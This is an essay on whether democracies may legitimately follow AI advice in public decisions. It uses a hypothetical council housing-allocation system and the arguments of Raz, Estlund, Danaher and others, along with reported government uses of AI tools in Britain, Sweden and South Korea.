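# Democratic limits on AI advice in public life: the philosophical arguments

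## When an AI's advice becomes authority

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to summarise evidence, rank cases, draft documents and suggest decisions. Officially, the decision usually stays with a minister, judge, caseworker or council. Philosophers and political theorists have asked whether that is enough to keep public decisions democratic, and in particular whether a democracy may routinely follow a system's advice when the advice is good. Their objections concern the right to rule, the reasons governments owe citizens, equality among citizens, and whether anyone can answer for the result. Most of these objections would apply even if the system were usually right.

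In a hypothetical case, a city council has fewer places in emergency housing than households asking for them. Each week an AI system ranks the households and recommends who should get a place. A motion before the council would put those recommendations into effect unless a majority of members rejects them in writing. One member, a professor of philosophy, opposes the motion, even though she grants that the system identifies the households in most danger more accurately than the council does.

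The motion changes the effect of a member's silence, although on paper it takes nothing away from the council. Suppose there are fifteen members. Until now, a list of placements has needed eight votes in favour. Under the motion, a list would take effect unless eight members rejected it in writing. If six members support a list, five oppose it and four have not read it, the list fails under the old rule and takes effect under the new one. It would take effect even if seven members opposed it and nobody supported it.

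### Theoretical and practical authority

The motion uses "authority" without distinguishing theoretical from practical authority. An expert has theoretical authority when her word is a reason to believe something. A court has practical authority because it can give people a duty to act by telling them to. If an engineer reports that a bridge is unsafe, drivers have a reason to believe it. A driver who distrusts the report and crosses may be foolish, but she hasn't disobeyed anyone. If a court orders the bridge shut, she has to keep off it even if she thinks the judge is wrong about the engineering. The engineer may know far more than the judge but still lack the power to close the bridge.

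An AI system can plausibly have theoretical authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) starts from the claim that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts, and asks how much special weight a rational person should give such a source once she has recognised it as an authority. Giving it full weight would be deference, which means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. But this question is about belief. A councillor could defer completely on whether one family is in greater danger than another without settling who gets the room. That decision puts a duty on the housing officer and leaves one family without a bed.

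A supporter of the motion can reply that the duty comes from the council, which has issued a standing instruction, much as a parliament might raise pensions each year by the rate of inflation. Nobody thinks that the statisticians who publish the inflation figure govern pensioners. The supporter is right about the formal source of the duty, since the system holds no office and can command no one. But the comparison is weaker when applied to what the duty requires. Legislators who tie pensions to an index have chosen a rule they can state, and they know roughly what it will do, whereas the councillors would be adopting in advance whatever the list turns out to contain.

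### Legitimacy and acceptance

Legitimacy is what makes it permissible for a body to make and enforce decisions over people. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) sets three conditions for properly using algorithms to exercise governing power: the power must aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures, and be held by people with the authority to use it. A more accurate housing list helps with the ends, but it doesn't change whether the procedure is legitimate or who has the authority to decide.

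Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often lose sight of who may decide, sometimes by confusing legitimacy with acceptance. In a tradition that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an institution is legitimate to the extent that the public believes it is. Social scientists can measure that belief and study what produces it. For example, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, argue that limited transparency, focused on justifying decisions, could be enough for the public to perceive AI decision-making as legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a person who calls the police use of facial recognition illegitimate is claiming that the police have no right to use it, not reporting public opinion, so a favourable poll would not refute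 her.

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht write openly of *perceived* legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that it is often unclear whether the writers they criticise have confused perceived with actual legitimacy or have simply chosen to study beliefs. They also see a practical use for studying beliefs, because an institution that depends on public support will change its conduct to keep it. Their stronger claim is that people are especially likely to misjudge whether an automated system is legitimate. People grow reluctant to re-examine an institution once it is part of daily life, computation gives an impression of objectivity, and many systems are proprietary, which makes informed scrutiny hard. If every resident told a pollster that she was content with the housing system, the council would learn that it could run the system without protest, but not whether it had the right to run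 it.

Stone and Mittelstadt identify a second confusion, between legitimacy and merits such as accuracy, fairness, expertise and efficiency. They ask why Magistrate Smith may set a defendant's bail and Joe, who is not a magistrate, may not. Joe would not gain that authority by having better judgment than Smith, just as a talent for investing does not entitle anyone to take over a careless friend's finances. Instrumentalists, who hold that a decision procedure is legitimate only because of the quality of its results, reject this separation. The professor and an instrumentalist could therefore agree on every fact about the housing system's accuracy and still disagree about what that accuracy implies for its legitimacy.

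Voters have already authorised the council to allocate rooms by electing it, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that existing legitimate powers need no second authorisation. But they add that automation often brings in outside specialists who make substantive policy choices without any authorisation of their own. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for pretrial detention, which they think transferred some of the state's influence over detention to the tool's maker, Northpointe. In the housing case, someone has to decide what counts as danger and how to weigh a missed emergency against a false alarm. By their account, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks AI raises no new demand for legitimation here, since governments use it inside systems that were already coercive. They answer that a change in who holds the power, or in the kind of power, creates a new relation that needs its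 own justification. In the council's case, Himmelreich's view looks reasonable if the councillors set the weights themselves, but much less so if a contractor sets them and the councillors never hear of it.

### Algocracy and the human in the loop

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher calls arrangements like this one algocracies. He defines an algocracy as a system of governance in which computer algorithms collect and organise the information officials use to make decisions, and so structure and constrain how people take part. He takes the term from the sociologist A. Aneesh, for whom prices play this role in a market, and laws and regulations play it in a bureaucracy. Danaher uses the word neutrally, without implying that machines seize power, and he expects algocratic systems to have real virtues. They can also operate within an ordinary bureaucracy.

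Danaher classifies how involved people remain in automated decisions, using terms from the debate about military drones, and applies them to tax enforcement. With a human *in* the loop, an algorithm selects people for audit only when an official asks it to. With a human *on* the loop, the system works through the data continuously and issues recommendations, or even summonses, by itself, while officials choose whether to follow them. With humans *out* of the loop, the machines do everything. The housing motion would move the council from the first position to the second, because members must now act before a family gets a room, whereas under the motion the family would get one unless they intervened. The council would be out of the loop if the system assigned rooms and released the keys and nobody could override it.

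These labels describe a person's place in the procedure but indicate little about what she can do there. Danaher himself notes that people in or on the loop may be ill-equipped to second-guess a system too complex for anyone to explain in human language, which leads into his wider argument from opacity. Much simpler obstacles can also leave people ill-equipped to second-guess a system.

### How advice gains force without a change in the law

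Suppose the council rejects the motion and keeps the system purely as an adviser. Even with no change in the rules, its recommendations could within a few years acquire much the same force as the motion would have given them. Several public bodies already meet some of the conditions for this.

An AI's advice can start to become authority when it is the default. An officer has to give the members a draft list, and the system has one ready. She then starts with a conclusion and looks for reasons to depart from it, where she used to start with the files. Three English councils, Barnet, Camden and Dorset, are testing a planning tool of this kind. According to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*, the prototype sorts and summarises householder applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment, with the aim of cutting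 an average case from eight weeks to four. A qualified officer will review and approve every assessment before any decision, but each application will reach that officer with a provisional answer attached.

Time pressure makes it harder to depart from the default. A housing officer with forty files and a seven-hour day has about ten minutes for each file. If a reasoned departure from the list takes half an hour, each one uses up the time for three families. Britain's immigration judges are under similar pressure. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals and a two-week deadline for decisions after a hearing. The judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the evidence, list the issues in dispute and fill in decision templates. Their instructions forbid using it for analysis,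 and the courts service says the tool is not used to weigh evidence or arguments. But a list of disputed issues already reflects a view of what the case is about, and a judge in a hurry has to notice for herself anything it omits.

A third ingredient is the burden of justifying a refusal. The council's motion requires a written justification from members who disagree and nothing from those who agree. There is a similar asymmetry in Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, a tool that recommends to caseworkers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which immigration cases to act on next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain a rejected recommendation but not an accepted one, and have longer to change a rejection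 than an acceptance. The group complained about these "design nudges" to the data protection regulator in August 2025. According to its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the complaint also covers a tool for reviewing migrants' GPS ankle tags, which allows the reviewer only to accept or reject its recommendation.

The Home Office describes IPIC differently. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom of information ruling by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, the ministry says IPIC is a set of business rules that was not trained on data. It says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, sets no targets for acceptance or rejection, and requires a further step before an accepted recommendation leads to any action. The Commissioner believed this account, but he was deciding whether the ministry could withhold documents and did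 not study how caseworkers behave. Both accounts could be true, because a manager can sincerely encourage rejections while the software makes each one take more effort. If IPIC is as simple as the Home Office maintains, advice can gain this kind of force without machine learning.

Finally, the council loses the staff who could judge for themselves. After following the list for five years, it has little reason to keep paying officers to draw up a rival one. The officers who remember how to do so leave, and their successors learn the job with the list in front of them. The members keep every formal power to refuse, but no one on the staff can tell them when to use it. This step is more a forecast than a finding. British ministers predict the reverse for planning, with new tools freeing officers for complex applications. They may be right, but householder applications make up nearly 70% of the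 total, and new officers plausibly learn to handle hard cases by working on simple ones like these.

### Case files, drafts and second opinions

In many of the cases from 2025 and 2026, AI doesn't make the decision but affects what a decision-maker reads, writes or thinks. *Artificial intelligence in the exercise of public authority and the democratic accountability* (2026), a study of Polish and European law, starts from these less visible uses: analysing and classifying case materials, and drafting decisions and the reasons for them. It argues that democratic accountability includes keeping the use of public power tied to the body with a democratic mandate to use it.

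Asylum casework in Britain is the best documented example. The Home Office uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that caseworkers with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction. Specialists checked every summary before use and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The quality of decisions looked similar with and without the tool, and none of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the second phase felt that a summary had influenced a decision. In April 2026 the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and have to read all the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

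The interviews only weakly support the claim of no influence, because a reader cannot notice the effect of a fact that a summary left out. Conditions have also changed since the pilot. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports that all asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April, that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the ministry does not tell claimants when it uses AI on their case. The group campaigns for a ban on such tools, but its evidence comes from ministers' answers and letters and from freedom-of-information responses.

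Legislators use chatbots to draft motions. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish motions that parliamentarians wrote before chatbots existed from machine-written versions of the same motions, then ran it on recent motions. In Sweden, 9.4% of motions from the 2025–2026 session contained at least one AI-assisted paragraph, up from 1.7% three years earlier, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. None of the AI-assisted motions included a disclosure. The classifier produced one false positive on motions from 2021, before the current tools existed. Because it detects style, it cannot show whether a member took an idea from the chatbot or only the phrasing.

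Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri on 3 August 2025 that he used AI tools quite often for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes the questions he asks them, including what others have done and "should we think the complete opposite?" His spokesman described the answers as a ballpark, but the AI researcher Virginia Dignum objected, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT", in the Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*. Her objection goes too far if it is aimed at what Kristersson reported, because a person who asks whether to think the opposite is testing his own view, and Swedes did elect the parliament to which he answers. The objection would apply if he came to adopt the answers because they were the chatbot's, and outsiders would have trouble noticing that change. Other mistakes are easier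 to detect. The OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) records that Kristersson's deputy, Ebba Busch, attributed an invented quotation to a real person that same summer. Someone who is misquoted can object, but nobody is in a position to object when a chatbot fails to mention an option to a prime minister.

In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, shared a response from Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies could attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). An opposition legislator, Na Kyung-won, replied that Gemini had also warned of a threat to the agencies' neutrality, and accused Lee of framing his question to get the answer he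 wanted. Lee's disclosure at least made that reply possible. Donald Trump declined to tell reporters how he used AI.

### When advice is unchecked

The professor's objection is strongest when the advice is unchecked, meaning that no one is both entitled and able to question, refuse or replace the adviser. A councillor may be entitled to reject any list but have no staff left to tell her which lists are bad. An asylum claimant may be entitled to dispute an inaccurate summary of her interview, but she can hardly do so if she does not know the summary exists. A retired housing officer, by contrast, may be able to see the mistake but have no standing to correct it. A council can have many people of both kinds and still lack a check if no one has both the power and the competence.

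Checks on an AI's advice vary in strength. A body that can question a recommendation but not refuse it has a weak check. A council that can refuse a single list has a stronger one, but it has an important gap if a contract or the loss of the council's own records prevents it from changing systems. By this standard, Kristersson had some check on his chatbots, since he could ignore them and ask human advisers instead.

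*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the extreme case. It argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation by a community of relative equals. If people came to regard an adviser as superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement, the condition would lapse, and deference to a legitimate authority would become blind deference. The argument concerns a machine far beyond human understanding, but the housing system could reach a similar position with quite modest abilities, as long as it was better than the people still employed to check it.

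## Does better judgement give a right to decide?

A supporter of the housing motion can agree that officers hurry, lose their skills and drift into following the list, and still ask why a council should check a system whose judgement is better than the council's. When worse judges check a better one, they will often overturn decisions that were right. Patients defer to surgeons and passengers to pilots, and few of them think they give up anything valuable. The families on the housing list suffer from every mistake, and it is hard to see why they should prefer an official who makes more mistakes.

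### Raz on following a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how one person's better judgement could give another a duty to obey. Under his normal justification thesis, someone normally has authority over other people if they are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by accepting that person's directives as binding than by working out for themselves what those reasons require. Hershovitz (2003) sets out this account and then criticises it in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*.

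Hershovitz's example is a patient, Andy, who knows no medicine. Andy already has a reason to take whichever drug will best cure him, and he is more likely to take it if he follows his doctor, Eboo, than if he chooses for himself. So Eboo has authority over Andy about medicines. Eboo may even have authority over Dave, a slightly better doctor, if worry about his own illness distorts Dave's judgement. Authority depends on how well a person does by following someone else, and greater knowledge is only the most common reason that following works.

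Raz also claims, in his pre-emption thesis, that a legitimate directive excludes some of a person's other reasons and takes their place. A request would only give her one more reason to weigh against the rest. She may still think about the excluded reasons, but she may not act on them. Raz compares this to a court's binding judgment, after which the parties can no longer rely on the original complaint.

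His argument for replacement also depends on the dependence thesis, the claim that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Suppose the housing system has placed a family third after taking account of a violent partner and a sick child. If an officer starts from that ranking and moves the family up because of the partner and the child, she counts the same facts twice.

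On this account, authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject. A new officer might do better by following the list in every case, while a colleague with twenty years' experience of domestic violence cases might do better by following it in all others. Raz also allows that a clearly mistaken directive may not replace a person's own reasons for acting. If two families' files have been mixed up, an officer who can see the mistake has no duty to follow the list.

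### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose the council tests the system on 1,000 past cases in which it is now known whether the household was in immediate danger. Officials working alone were right in 800 cases, and the system was right in 900. The council then shows the officials the system's answers and lets them override any they disagree with. They override 150 answers, of which 100 were right and 50 were wrong. With the overrides, 900 − 100 + 50 = 850 of the final answers are right.

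In general, if officials override *n* answers and are right in a proportion *p* of them, they gain *np* correct decisions and lose *n*(1 − *p*), a net change of *n*(2*p* − 1). This is positive only when *p* is more than one half. In the example, *p* is one third, so the change is 150 × (2/3 − 1), a loss of 50 correct decisions.

The rule concerns only the cases in which the official and the system disagree. She is right in 80% of all cases, but much less often in these. Suppose her mistakes had no connection with the system's. She would be right in 80 of the 100 cases the system got wrong, and wrong in 180 of the 900 it got right. She would disagree with it 260 times and be right in 80 of those, or about 31%, which is well under half. If she overrode it every time, the number of correct decisions would go back to 800. The officials in the example, who were right in a third of their overrides,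 would have done almost as well by picking at random which of these disagreements to override.

The same rule supports more selective overriding. If the officials had intervened in only 40 cases and been right in 30, the total would have risen to 920. They might manage this where they know something that isn't in the file, such as what a neighbour said on the doorstep. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), draws a similar point from Aristotle. The best performer on a test would do worse alone than the top several working together, even though adding the others lowers the group's average ability. So even if the system is the best single judge of danger, the best arrangement may still include people. Whether real reviewers can pick out the right cases is an empirical question, and the supporter can point out that these officials did not.

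Although the officials overrode the system poorly, the council still made 850 correct decisions, up from 800 before it had the system. The supporter complains that the council would have made fifty more if the officials had not had the last word, and she wants to know what the families got in return.

### Judging institutions by their results

Her complaint can be supported by instrumentalism about democracy. The philosopher Richard Arneson, a leading defender of this view, holds that whether people have a right to a share of political power depends entirely on the results of their having it. By that standard, if the motion yields 900 correct decisions and the alternative yields 850, and nothing else differs, the motion is more legitimate.

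Danaher prefers a mixed view, which looks at procedures as well as outcomes, partly because pure instrumentalism could justify cruelty to witnesses if cruelty made verdicts more accurate. He anticipates the instrumentalist's reply that the witness's suffering is an outcome too, and concludes that the line between outcomes and procedures is too fuzzy to settle the matter. But that reply complicates the case for the motion. If every effect counts as an outcome, the council has to include the officers' loss of skill and the bitterness of a family that nobody would listen to, and these may outweigh a lead of fifty correct decisions.

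In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, by appealing to the rights of people who have to live with a decision. His competence principle is roughly that it is unjust to impose important decisions on people when an incompetent body has made them. A defendant could make the same complaint about a jury that ignored the evidence. Brennan argues that, by this standard, restricting the vote is less intrinsically unjust than giving it to everyone. He does not need to say that experts have earned power, because in his argument incompetence takes away a person's claim to rule and experts are the people who still have one. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about the article, calls this a clever response to the charge that epistocrats infer a right to power from expertise.

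This argument helps the motion less than it may seem to. Officials who get four in five cases right are not incompetent in any ordinary sense, so a fixed threshold of competence would probably let them continue. If the threshold instead rose to match the best judge available, every official in the country would become incompetent as soon as a better system became available. Even then, disqualifying the officials would not give the system the right to decide, just as dismissing a juror does not give the seat to the most capable person in the public gallery.

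### The argument for epistocracy

Danaher reconstructs the argument for epistocracy in four steps from Estlund, who rejects its conclusion:

1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, against which people should judge the legitimacy of public decision-making.
2. In any society, some people know those outcomes better than others do.
3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
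4. Therefore, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when authority is concentrated in an elite with superior knowledge.

This applies to the council if we substitute the housing system for the knowledgeable people. Danaher adopts the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's point that better judges need not be a permanent or generally superior class. They may be better at a few decisions for a short time. A system that ranks emergency housing cases well but can do nothing else would qualify as a better judge in this sense.

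#### Are there correct answers?

Some democrats reject the argument at its first step, by denying that political questions have correct answers. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, thinks the consequences of this denial are too hard to accept. He uses "true" in a minimal sense, so that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Someone who denies even this has to treat civil rights campaigners as confused, since they thought the laws they opposed were wrong whatever a legislature had decided. She also has trouble explaining why a vote is better than a coin toss, which treats everyone equally because nobody can change the result.

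The housing case supports Estlund on this point. If a council gave its last room to a man with a second home instead of a family fleeing violence, it would have made a mistake even if it had voted properly. But step 1 also makes a decision's legitimacy depend on whether it is correct. Someone who thinks fair procedure alone makes a decision legitimate can reject step 1 and still admit that councils make terrible mistakes.

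#### Who could verify that the system finds them?

Estlund finds the second step very hard to deny. It requires only that some people know more than others, not that rulers be infallible, and nearly everyone thinks that some people's political judgement is worse than most. For AI systems, the corresponding evidence is strongest on prediction. Danaher's article, which predates today's chatbots, cites work by the psychologist Paul Meehl and the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout to show that algorithms already predicted better than human experts in some fields.

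Forecasting is an unusually clear test of judgement. Whether an event happened by a given date can be checked once the date has passed, and the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the forecaster. People who forecast badly can therefore still recognise someone who forecasts well.

A housing system's record is harder to check. Suppose it predicts that a family will be attacked within a month, and the council gives the family a room. If no attack follows, nobody knows whether the prediction was wrong or the room prevented the attack. The council could instead compare the system's answers with those of an experienced panel. But then "right in 900 cases" would mean that the system agreed with the panel 900 times, and the panel's mistakes would count as correct answers.

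Even perfect predictions would not settle how to weigh one mistake against another, and a simple count of mistakes gives them equal weight. Suppose the council thinks leaving a family in danger is four times as bad as giving a room to a household that could have waited, and that all 150 overrides changed a "no" to a "yes". The officials then rescued 50 families but made 100 unnecessary placements. If each unnecessary placement counts as a loss of 1, the total gain is 200 and the total loss is 100, so the officials improved the result while making it less accurate. With these weights, an official should change a "no" to a "yes" whenever she has more than a one in five chance of being right, but should change a "yes" to a "no" only if that chance is more than four in five.

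No forecasting record can show that four is the right number. If the council chooses the number, the council has made the value judgement and the system can apply it. If the system proposes the number and the council adopts it out of deference, the council is treating the system as a moral expert. Estlund observes that people accept technical experts more readily than moral ones, but that purely technical expertise would support weaker conclusions about who should rule. His version of the argument concerns superior knowledge of the standards for judging decisions, and evidence that a system forecasts well is not direct evidence that it has such knowledge.

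A supporter might reply that people do recognise better moral judgement in others without waiting for events to prove it. A councillor may come to trust a colleague who keeps noticing things that the rest later agree were important, and an AI system could earn trust in the same way. This seems right, but the trust comes from assessing the colleague's reasons. A council that stopped assessing reasons could not gather more evidence of this kind or notice that the old evidence was out of date.

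#### What makes the expert the boss?

Suppose there are correct answers and an AI system finds more of them. Estlund grants both claims about human experts for the sake of argument, but rejects the inference from knowing better to having authority. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy and answers the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He admits that deciding a life-and-death medical question by a vote would be stupid. But a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to the government that rules them.

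To explain why expertise is not enough to justify authority, Estlund proposes an acceptability requirement, under which no one has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, a state could not rightly use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, because their doubts would count despite being mistaken. Some objections do not count, such as those of a person who rejects equality because he thinks his race has a right to rule others. Estlund says that crazy and vicious views are disqualified and that many false ones are not, but he does not specify most of the boundary between them.

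Estlund uses the requirement to rule out what he calls invidious comparisons, which are claims that some citizens judge political questions better than others and should therefore have more power. The hardest case is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give everyone a vote and educated people extra votes. Estlund accepts that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely, but it does not follow that the educated citizens within a population should have more votes, because other traits they share may cancel the benefit of their education. In many societies they are disproportionately rich, white or male. Mill could respond by giving the extra votes to a sample of graduates that matches the population by race, class and gender.

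Estlund then imagines critics who suspect that the sample contains a higher proportion of racists than the population, which nobody could test in practice. Other critics might suspect a distorting feature that nobody has thought of yet. In his invented example, the highly educated also turn out to be sexually frustrated, and rule with an irrational puritanism. Such suspicions may be false, but he does not think they are crazy, given how privileged rulers have behaved in the past, and that is enough to block Mill's justification.

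Estlund argues that democracy does not fail the same test, although any voting system lets some people rule others. On his account, majority rule subjects the minority to the majority on each decision, but unequal voting rights also place some people formally and permanently under certain others. That additional relationship needs its own justification, and if no justification is acceptable, the default is to do without it.

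### When the better judge is a machine

The housing system ranks households, but it does not rank citizens by their judgement. Nobody gains a vote under the motion, and the list binds an officer with a doctorate and one who left school at sixteen equally. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) has the citizen with fewer votes ask "why them and not me?" The housing system gives no other citizens more say, so the extra burden he places on unequal voting seems to disappear when the expert is a machine, unless the machine stands in for a group of people. Danaher considers the suggestion that the real power belongs to those who program such systems, and replies that this would turn the threat of algocracy back into the threat of epistocracy. If a contractor sets the weights in the housing system because it knows best, citizens can again ask why the contractor should decide and not them.

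The acceptability requirement is broader than the ban on comparing citizens, because it applies to every claim to authority. Someone still has to assert that the system judges better than the officials, and a resident can doubt this without being crazy or vicious. Estlund's argument about the educated also has a close counterpart here, since a system that learned from past decisions may have picked up faults along with its skill, such as underrating the danger to women who never call the police. The council cannot test for a fault that nobody has thought of, but it can investigate a suspected one more thoroughly than anyone could investigate Mill's graduates. For example, it can submit the same file twice with only the address changed, or remove the police reports and see how the ranking changes.

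If the mere possibility of an unknown fault were enough to rule out the system, it would rule out the housing officers too. They may have biases that nobody has identified, yet few people think every reasonable resident must accept that the officers have better judgement before the officers may allocate a room. Estlund's view can allow for this, because he is not sure he would want to reject the greater formal power of elected legislators, appointed officials and judges. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and deny that people face a choice between democracy and epistocracy. They argue that a well-functioning representative democracy itself produces epistocratic rule, in ways that avoid Estlund's objections about disagreement and demographics.

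This gives the supporter a better argument than accuracy alone. If voters may choose people they consider better judges to govern them, perhaps councillors may choose a better judge to draw up a list. Estlund's reply defeats the claim that the system has a right to decide because it is accurate, but it is much less effective against a council that claims the right for itself, as the elected body, and uses the system because it believes the system is accurate. However, voters can remove a representative they have come to distrust, so the comparison holds only if councillors can also withdraw their choice.

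### Doubts about the acceptability requirement

Without the complaint about ranking citizens, a critic of the motion who follows Estlund has to rely on the acceptability requirement alone, and several philosophers doubt that it is strong enough. As Estlund reports the criticisms in David Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch says that the book offers little positive argument for the requirement and decides which views are qualified in an ad hoc way. Estlund answers that defending a principle against objections is one of the main ways to support it, and that he also gives a positive reason, taken from John Rawls's extension of the idea of toleration. The reason is that it is hard to see how some people may command others whose views are reasonable and conscientious when those others could not accept any justification for the command. He adds that people can judge particular cases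 sensibly without a general theory, as Enoch does when he finds something wrong with subjecting atheists to church doctrine. Two years later, in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund conceded to two other critics that he had said little in the requirement's favour beyond defending it against objections.

The complaint about ad hoc boundaries matters more for machines than for popes. Presumably a resident who thinks a demon possesses the housing system is disqualified, and one who suspects that it favours families who write good letters is not. The status of a resident who objects to any machine judging people's needs, whatever its record, is much less clear. Many thoughtful people hold that view, and many others regard it as a prejudice. Estlund's cases do not settle whether it disqualifies the resident, and the legitimacy of the motion could depend on the answer.

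Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to epistocracy would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Estlund tries to avoid this problem by appealing to a default, on which people keep their equal votes if no one can justify having more power than others. This default works less well for emergency housing. Families need rooms tonight, and a requirement that denied authority to both the officials and the system would leave them outside.

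Philosophers also disagree about how much violating the requirement matters. Brennan considers the possibility that epistocracy and democracy are both unjust, epistocracy because it breaks the acceptability requirement and democracy because it breaks the competence principle. He thinks democracy's injustice would be worse. If he is right that the two can be compared, a reasonable objection to the housing system has to be weighed against fifty better decisions and is no longer enough by itself to rule the system out.

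Another criticism concerns Estlund's account of why people should obey a democracy. He relies on normative consent, which binds people who never consented if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that this would bind people to whichever procedure best solved the moral problems that make refusal wrong, and that such a procedure would be chosen for the knowledge it draws on, not for being democratic. If a family is in danger, the council has a strong moral reason to accept help in finding it a room, and by this argument, the better the help, the stronger the duty to accept it. Estlund can resist this only by pointing out that some qualified citizens would reject the better procedure, so he needs the acceptability requirement here too.

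Enoch's remaining criticism, as Estlund reports it, is that anyone who prefers correct decisions to the best overall consequences makes a fetish of decisions. Estlund replies that people want criminal courts to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, not to stimulate the economy, and that this is not fetishistic. The exchange leads him to distinguish two aims that the motion treats as one. A council might want the arrangement that itself makes the most correct decisions, or the one that leads to the most correct decisions over time, and Estlund is open to either.

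The difference could lead an instrumentalist to oppose the motion. Suppose that letting officials practise on real cases causes fifty extra mistakes a year, but that once in five years their experience allows them to catch a fault in the system that would otherwise have caused 300. Over those five years, the practice causes 250 mistakes and prevents 300. The figures are invented, and a rarer or smaller fault could reverse the result. But they illustrate how a system can be more accurate than its overseers every year and still not be worth following unchecked.

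### Procedure, and where expertise runs out

Other objections to government by the better judge do not depend on Estlund's requirement. Hershovitz argues that Raz's thesis covers only the content of directives and leaves out how anyone arrived at them. That is fine for some authorities. A patient doesn't care whether her doctor read the research or asked a colleague, as long as the treatment is the best available. But citizens care how governments decide, and not only because open procedures tend to produce better laws. Hershovitz thinks a government that makes important decisions behind closed doors fails to respect people as agents in their own self-government, even when it decides well. He concludes that making decisions together can matter more than getting them right.

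A defender of Raz could count procedure among the reasons that already apply to people. If a citizen has reason to follow fair procedures, she acts better on her reasons by obeying a fairly elected council. Hershovitz rejects this because any true theory of legitimacy would then count as an instance of the thesis, which would make the thesis empty. He also points out that Raz does not argue this way. Raz treats choices that people should make for themselves, such as whom to befriend, as exceptions to the thesis, even though the government might choose better friends for some people than they would choose themselves.

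Raz and Hershovitz disagree less about the principle than about how much bad decision-making participation can excuse. Raz accepts that the value of participation may justify some shortfall in results. Hershovitz would tolerate more, but accepts that a fair procedure which consistently produced disasters might undermine the values that made people want it. Fifty mistakes in 1,000 is far from a disaster, but his argument still doesn't justify the officials' power to override the system, because the families take no part in the decision whether or not an official overrules it. His argument supports residents' power to take part in deciding how the city allocates rooms, and a council could preserve that while giving its officials very little discretion.

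Fabienne Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, distinguishes two versions of the objection to inferring authority from expertise. One is that expertise is necessary for authority but not sufficient, and the other is that expertise is irrelevant to authority. The philosopher Stephen Darwall takes the second view. His example is a financial expert who knows how someone should save for retirement. The saver would be wise to follow her advice, but he is not answerable to her if he doesn't. Raz conceded that expertise supports practical authority only when combined with other considerations, such as people's need to coordinate, so even on his theory the system's 900 correct answers alone would not give it authority.

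Peter nevertheless thinks that expertise can be a basis for legitimate authority when a directive also activates a reason people already have. Drivers, for example, have a reason to keep to the same side of the road, but they don't know how to act on it until someone announces which side. The directive must also be based on knowledge. A flight attendant who shouts random instructions in a burning plane does not have legitimate authority, even if the instructions happen to get everyone out.

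Peter's conditions fit part of the council's work. Officers have a reason to work from one list, because otherwise two of them may promise the same room, and the list in force shows them which family to call. The council need not be the expert, since Peter holds that an authority may either have the expertise itself or be prepared to defer to it. She also holds that disregarding available expertise is a source of illegitimacy, so a council that ignored a well-tested forecast of which families were about to be attacked could lose legitimacy. This is the best support the motion gets from anyone who denies that knowing better is enough to give a right to decide.

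But Peter also thinks that many political questions have no expert answer, including some about social services. Both the facts and the values are hard to establish, and people can validly contest what the experts say. When that happens, authority has to come from people's accountability to one another. Two people in a dispute can appoint an arbitrator and accept the result as binding without believing that it shows who was right. An elected council can have authority in much the same way over questions that experts can't settle.

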